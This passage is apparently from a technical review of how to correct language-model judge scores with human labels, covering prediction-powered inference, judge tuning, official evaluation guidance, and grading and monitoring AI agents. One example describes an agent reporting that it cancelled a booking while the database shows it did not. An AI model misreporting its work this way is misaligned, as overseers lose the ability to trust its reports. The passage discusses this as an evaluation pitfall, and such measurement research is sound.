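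At step m, N + n − m + 1 items remain, and an item selected with probability 1/(N + n − m + 1) gets a weight of 1. With n = 100 and N = 900, an item with twice that probability on the first draw gets a weight of 0.55, and one with half that probability gets 1.9. For any fixed λ, the weighted estimate is unbiased whatever selection probabilities the evaluator chooses, as long as every remaining item has some chance of selection. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues give every remaining item some chance by occasionally drawing one uniformly at random.

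Badly chosen probabilities can make estimates less accurate. The team tested their method with 500 labels on four tables of numerical data and two image collections, repeating each test 1,000 times. On the images, active selection without machine labels was less accurate than random sampling because the second model, which sets the probabilities, predicted errors poorly. It gave low probabilities to some items with large errors, and the large weights on those items made the estimate noisy.

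Adding machine labels mostly solved this, because the weights applied only to the part of each error that the machine labels did not explain. The combined method beat random sampling in every test except Tiny-ImageNet with λ = 1, where it tied. Setting λ = 0.5 did better on that dataset. Updating λ as labels came in was usually almost as accurate as using the best fixed value, though it introduced a small bias that shrank with more labels.

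### A judge tuned on the correction labels

A judge tuned on the correction labels makes fewer mistakes on those items than on others. Suppose a judge's pass rate is 10 points too high. The evaluator studies its mistakes on 100 human-labelled answers and rewrites its prompt until the pass rate on those answers is 2 points too high. On new answers, the pass rate is still 6 points too high. The correction, calculated from the same 100 answers, subtracts 2 points and leaves the estimate 4 points too high.

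Song and colleagues use the term "double-dipping" for training a predictor and correcting it with the same data. In their house-price experiment, reusing the sales data this way produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

If labels are too scarce to set some aside for tuning, the evaluator can divide them into, say, five parts, train an annotator on four and measure its errors on the fifth, then rotate. This works for an annotator that a computer can retrain, but less well for a prompt that a person rewrites by hand, because the person remembers mistakes from the other parts.

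Examples in a judge's prompt count as tuning data too, so the evaluator should leave them out of the correction set. They can also distort the judge's scores directly. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers to questions about videos fixed and changed only the share of accepted answers among the judge's examples. When most examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one dataset and 15.6 on another, but the judge agreed with people no better than before. An equal excess of rejections had no such effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four sets of them. Correcting the scores with fresh human labels would remove the inflation from the average, as long as the examples stay the same for every item.

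### Perfect agreement on a small sample

A judge that agrees with people on all 30 labelled answers may still be wrong on up to 9.5% of answers, at the 95% confidence level. If it wrongly passes an extra 5% of answers, the corrected score is 5 points too high, and with a large pool the interval around that score is too narrow to include the true value.

Arawjo suggests adding two invented items as a stopgap, because evalstats does not yet detect perfect agreement, and advises researchers to disclose them. For pass-or-fail scores at full weight, these items leave the estimate unchanged and widen the interval to about ± 9 points, enough to cover the 5-point error.

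## How machine labels are used in practice, and where correction is untested

Researchers who rely on machine labels rarely correct them. When Arawjo searched the full text of the ACM's library of computing research for "prediction-powered inference", he got only ten results.

### Benchmarks and published studies

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo cites this figure as evidence that statistics is an afterthought in AI evaluation.

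Of these benchmarks, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer, and 17.1% used a language-model judge, usually alongside another metric. Judges may well be more common in benchmarks published since.

Researchers also use judge scores as data in controlled experiments. Arawjo gives eleven examples of papers that ran significance tests directly on judge scores, on subjects including chatbot flattery, disability bias and family conflict over homework. His simulations show that such tests can report false differences even when a judge agrees closely with people. He asked some of the researchers for their data, but they could not share it because of ethics constraints, so it is unclear how many of the findings would hold after correction.

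Correcting a judge's errors does not help if the benchmark's questions test the wrong ability. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability.

### Official guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The network says evaluators should validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample. They "may also consider" prediction-powered inference (PPI), an option listed along with using several judges. The guidance sets no minimum number of human labels.

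The network also tells evaluators to keep the data they use to adjust an evaluation separate from the data they use for the final results. Applying this rule to the judge's prompt would prevent the undersized corrections that come from tuning a judge on the correction labels. However, the suggested starting point is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning, which would leave only 40 to 60 items of a 200-item test for the final score.

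The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the institute gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. This interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for grading errors. To address judge errors, the institute asks evaluators to disclose how far people audited automated scores and suggests spot checks to catch and correct systematic mistakes.

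A spot check corrects a score only if the evaluator extrapolates the error rate to the unchecked answers. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 100 of 1,000 answers. People check a random 50, find five false passes and change them to fails. This lowers the model's score by half a point, although it was 10 points too high. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) would apply the 10% error rate from the checked answers to the whole set and remove the full 10 points on average.

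In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Arawjo, NIST asks for confidence intervals in the draft. A later NIST publication demonstrates statistical models of uncertainty on 22 language models, using three benchmarks with known answers, where judge error is not the main concern. In another project, presented in a webinar, NIST (2026) described "measurement probes" for AI agents, which use a language-model judge to check each claim an agent makes against the source it cites.

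The international network's guidance does not cover agents, safeguard testing, tests of how models tend to behave, or assessments that need expert graders. Human labels are often most expensive in these areas, so evaluators there have the strongest reason to rely on machine labels.

### Graders checked against people

When evaluators do compare a grader with people, they usually report the comparison without using it to correct the final score:

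| Material graded | Human check | Use of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Papers for a review (Bean and colleagues) | 50 papers | Accuracy reported |
| Professional work in GDPval | Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks | Agreement reported, with experts still the standard |
| Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | Human verdicts on earlier and newer models | Judge tuned on the earlier models, and its errors on the newer ones reported |
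| Business advice in EuroExec | Two experts for each of 2,478 responses | Comparison reported, with final scores from the experts |

Bean and colleagues' review itself relied on uncorrected machine labels. GPT-4o mini screened 2,189 candidate papers and kept 522, which the experts then read. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, its F1 score was 84%. The experts could remove papers that the model had wrongly kept, but they never saw the ones it had wrongly rejected. If its precision and recall were equal, it missed about one eligible paper in six. That would bias the 16.0% figure only if the missed papers used statistics more or less often than the eligible papers it kept. Reading a random sample of the rejected papers would have shown whether they did.

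*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger check. For it, 47 experts wrote 413 business questions, such as how to handle a hiring decision that requires consulting a German works council. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers, and DeepSeek V4-Pro then graded the same answers with the same instructions.

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences between them. It gave the best model, Fable 5, an average of 4.54 out of 5, compared with 4.14 from the experts. It gave the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04 from the experts. Subtracting the judge's error on Fable 5 from Mistral Large's score would lower it to 2.32, which is further from the experts' score than the original 2.72. Each model therefore needs its own human labels to correct the judge's scores, as in the Remote Labor Index.

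Although people gave the final scores, machine labels influenced which questions they graded. A Gemini model first graded Claude Haiku 4.5's answer to each question against the author's checklist, and the question could enter the benchmark only if the answer met no more than 60% of the checklist. Authors rewrote their questions until they passed, which took about 30 attempts on average. A question could therefore get in because it was hard or because Gemini graded the answer too harshly. Correcting the final scores would not undo this selection.

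### Why agents are harder to grade

An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the record of those steps may not show whether the agent succeeded, because the evidence is in a file, a database or the state of a screen.

Correcting a judge's labels against human labels can fail when both rely on the same misleading evidence. Suppose an agent reports that it has cancelled a booking, and its log shows no error, but the booking is still in the database. A judge and a person who both read the log will pass the agent. Because their labels agree, the correction leaves the false pass in the score. To catch the error, the reference label has to come from the database.

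A survey by You et al. covers judges that gather such evidence themselves, for example by reopening files or running code again. They compared five such judges, on benchmarks mostly concerned with preferences, and found uneven gains. Active checking also takes more work per record, so an evaluator may be able to collect fewer machine labels. With 100 human labels, an active judge with a ρ² of 0.5 on 100 further records gives an effective sample size of 133. A judge that takes less work per record, with a ρ² of 0.3 on 900 further records, gives 137.

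Many tasks also have several acceptable outcomes. You et al. warn that a judge without outside evidence may penalise a valid approach just because it is unfamiliar. Such errors would most affect agents that work in unusual ways, so a correction measured on a conventional agent would leave an inventive agent's score too low.

Repeated runs of a task add less information than the same number of independent records. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks ten times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating success on tasks of this kind, the 500 records are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and more runs of the same tasks could never raise that above 100. The choice of records for human labelling also matters. If people label all ten runs of ten tasks, their 100 labels are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. If they label two runs of each of the 50 tasks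 instead, the 100 labels are equivalent to about 67.

### A corrected evaluation of agent records

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for computing corrected averages, and tests it on agent safety. The test used R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants in five areas, including programming, finance and the web. Experts had labelled each conversation by whether the assistant's behaviour posed a security risk, and a frontier language model then judged them all.

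The experts found a risk in about 52.5% of conversations, and the machine judge found one in 65.5%. Merad and colleagues tested the correction by drawing 100 expert labels, hiding the rest, and repeating this 1,000 times. Intervals based only on the judge's labels missed the true rate even at the 95% level, while the corrected intervals contained it about as often as intended. With the correction, 100 expert labels gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would have given without it.

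The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' was 0.59. At that correlation, the savings formula predicts an effective sample size of 140. The largest effective sample size, 157, came from dividing the conversations into the five areas and taking more labels in those where the judge's verdicts varied most. Choosing conversations by the judge's stated uncertainty worked about as well but was less simple.

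As with other rare failures, the gain from adding the judge's labels would almost disappear if only 1% of conversations were risky. The published figures imply that the judge flagged about 92% of the risky conversations and 36% of the safe ones. At those rates, 100 expert labels combined with the judge's labels would in that case give about as precise an estimate as 101 expert labels alone.

The R-Judge experiment did not test whether an agent had really changed a database, or how to handle repeated runs of one task, because each conversation has a single yes-or-no label and the experts judged a finished record. GLIDE does include methods for grouped data, which treat each group's average as one observation. However, people must label whole groups, so 100 labels on tasks with ten runs each would provide only ten observations.

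The choice of interval matters with so few observations. Merad and colleagues recommend about 50 labelled samples for intervals based on the normal approximation, and below that they use bootstrap intervals, which resample the data. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because most versions he tested were too narrow. His warning comes mainly from tests of ordinary averages, while GLIDE uses a bootstrap designed for corrected averages. The published coverage tests of that bootstrap used 500 human labels, so it is unclear which advice is right for 20 or 30 agent tasks.

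### Monitoring agents after release

A company may want to check an agent's failure rate every week. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 weeks is 92%. GLIDE's monitor uses a lower bound on the failure rate that is meant to hold at all checks simultaneously, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds a limit fixed in advance. Machine labels can make the alarm come sooner by making each week's estimate more precise.

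The monitor tracks the average over the whole history, so it is slow to detect a change after a long stable period. If an agent fails 5% of the time for 40 weeks and 15% afterwards, its running average takes another 40 weeks to reach 10%. Merad and colleagues suggest averaging over a recent window to restore sensitivity. They tested the monitor on simulated data, in which each batch had 50 human labels and the relationship between the judge's labels and human labels never changed. In real use, users and software change, and Merad and colleagues say the method's assumptions commonly fail because labels were collected earlier than the data they correct.

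### When the reference label is doubtful

In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts' rubric scores for the same response was only 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the more objective checklist. As with chatbot votes, this disagreement limits the savings. If experts' scores differ from a shared standard by independent errors of similar size, even a judge whose scores matched the standard exactly would have a ρ² of 0.29 with one expert's scores, which limits the gain to 1.4-fold. Averaging two experts per response would raise the limit to 1.8-fold but double the number of gradings. Part of the 0.29 comes from differences between models, so the limits for any single model would be lower.

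DeepSeek's rankings of the six answers to a question matched an individual expert's (rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.51) better than two experts' rankings matched each other (0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's more extreme scores. Another possible reason is that a comparison of two experts includes both experts' personal variation, whereas a consistent judge adds little of its own. The result does not show that DeepSeek is more accurate than an expert.

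Arawjo points out that PPI requires raters to label a random sample of items, but does not require the raters to be error-free. A mistake all the raters share remains in the corrected score. Arawjo leaves a full treatment of several disagreeing raters to future work, as do Merad and colleagues.

Correcting a good judge's score with labels from less qualified raters can make it worse. RAND found that a language-model grader with a single rubric matched or exceeded the accuracy of nonexpert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Suppose 20% of a model's reports contain a serious error, and the judge finds errors in 18% but nonexperts in only 8%. Using the nonexperts' labels as the reference would move the estimate to about 8%, further from the truth.

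When a strong model replaces the human graders, it may favour its own output. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded models' work by hand and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Expert labels on a random sample of comparisons between model and human work could correct this preference if the experts can recognise the better work. On tasks where they cannot, evaluators need a reference label that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the output, such as whether a program runs correctly or a forecast comes true.
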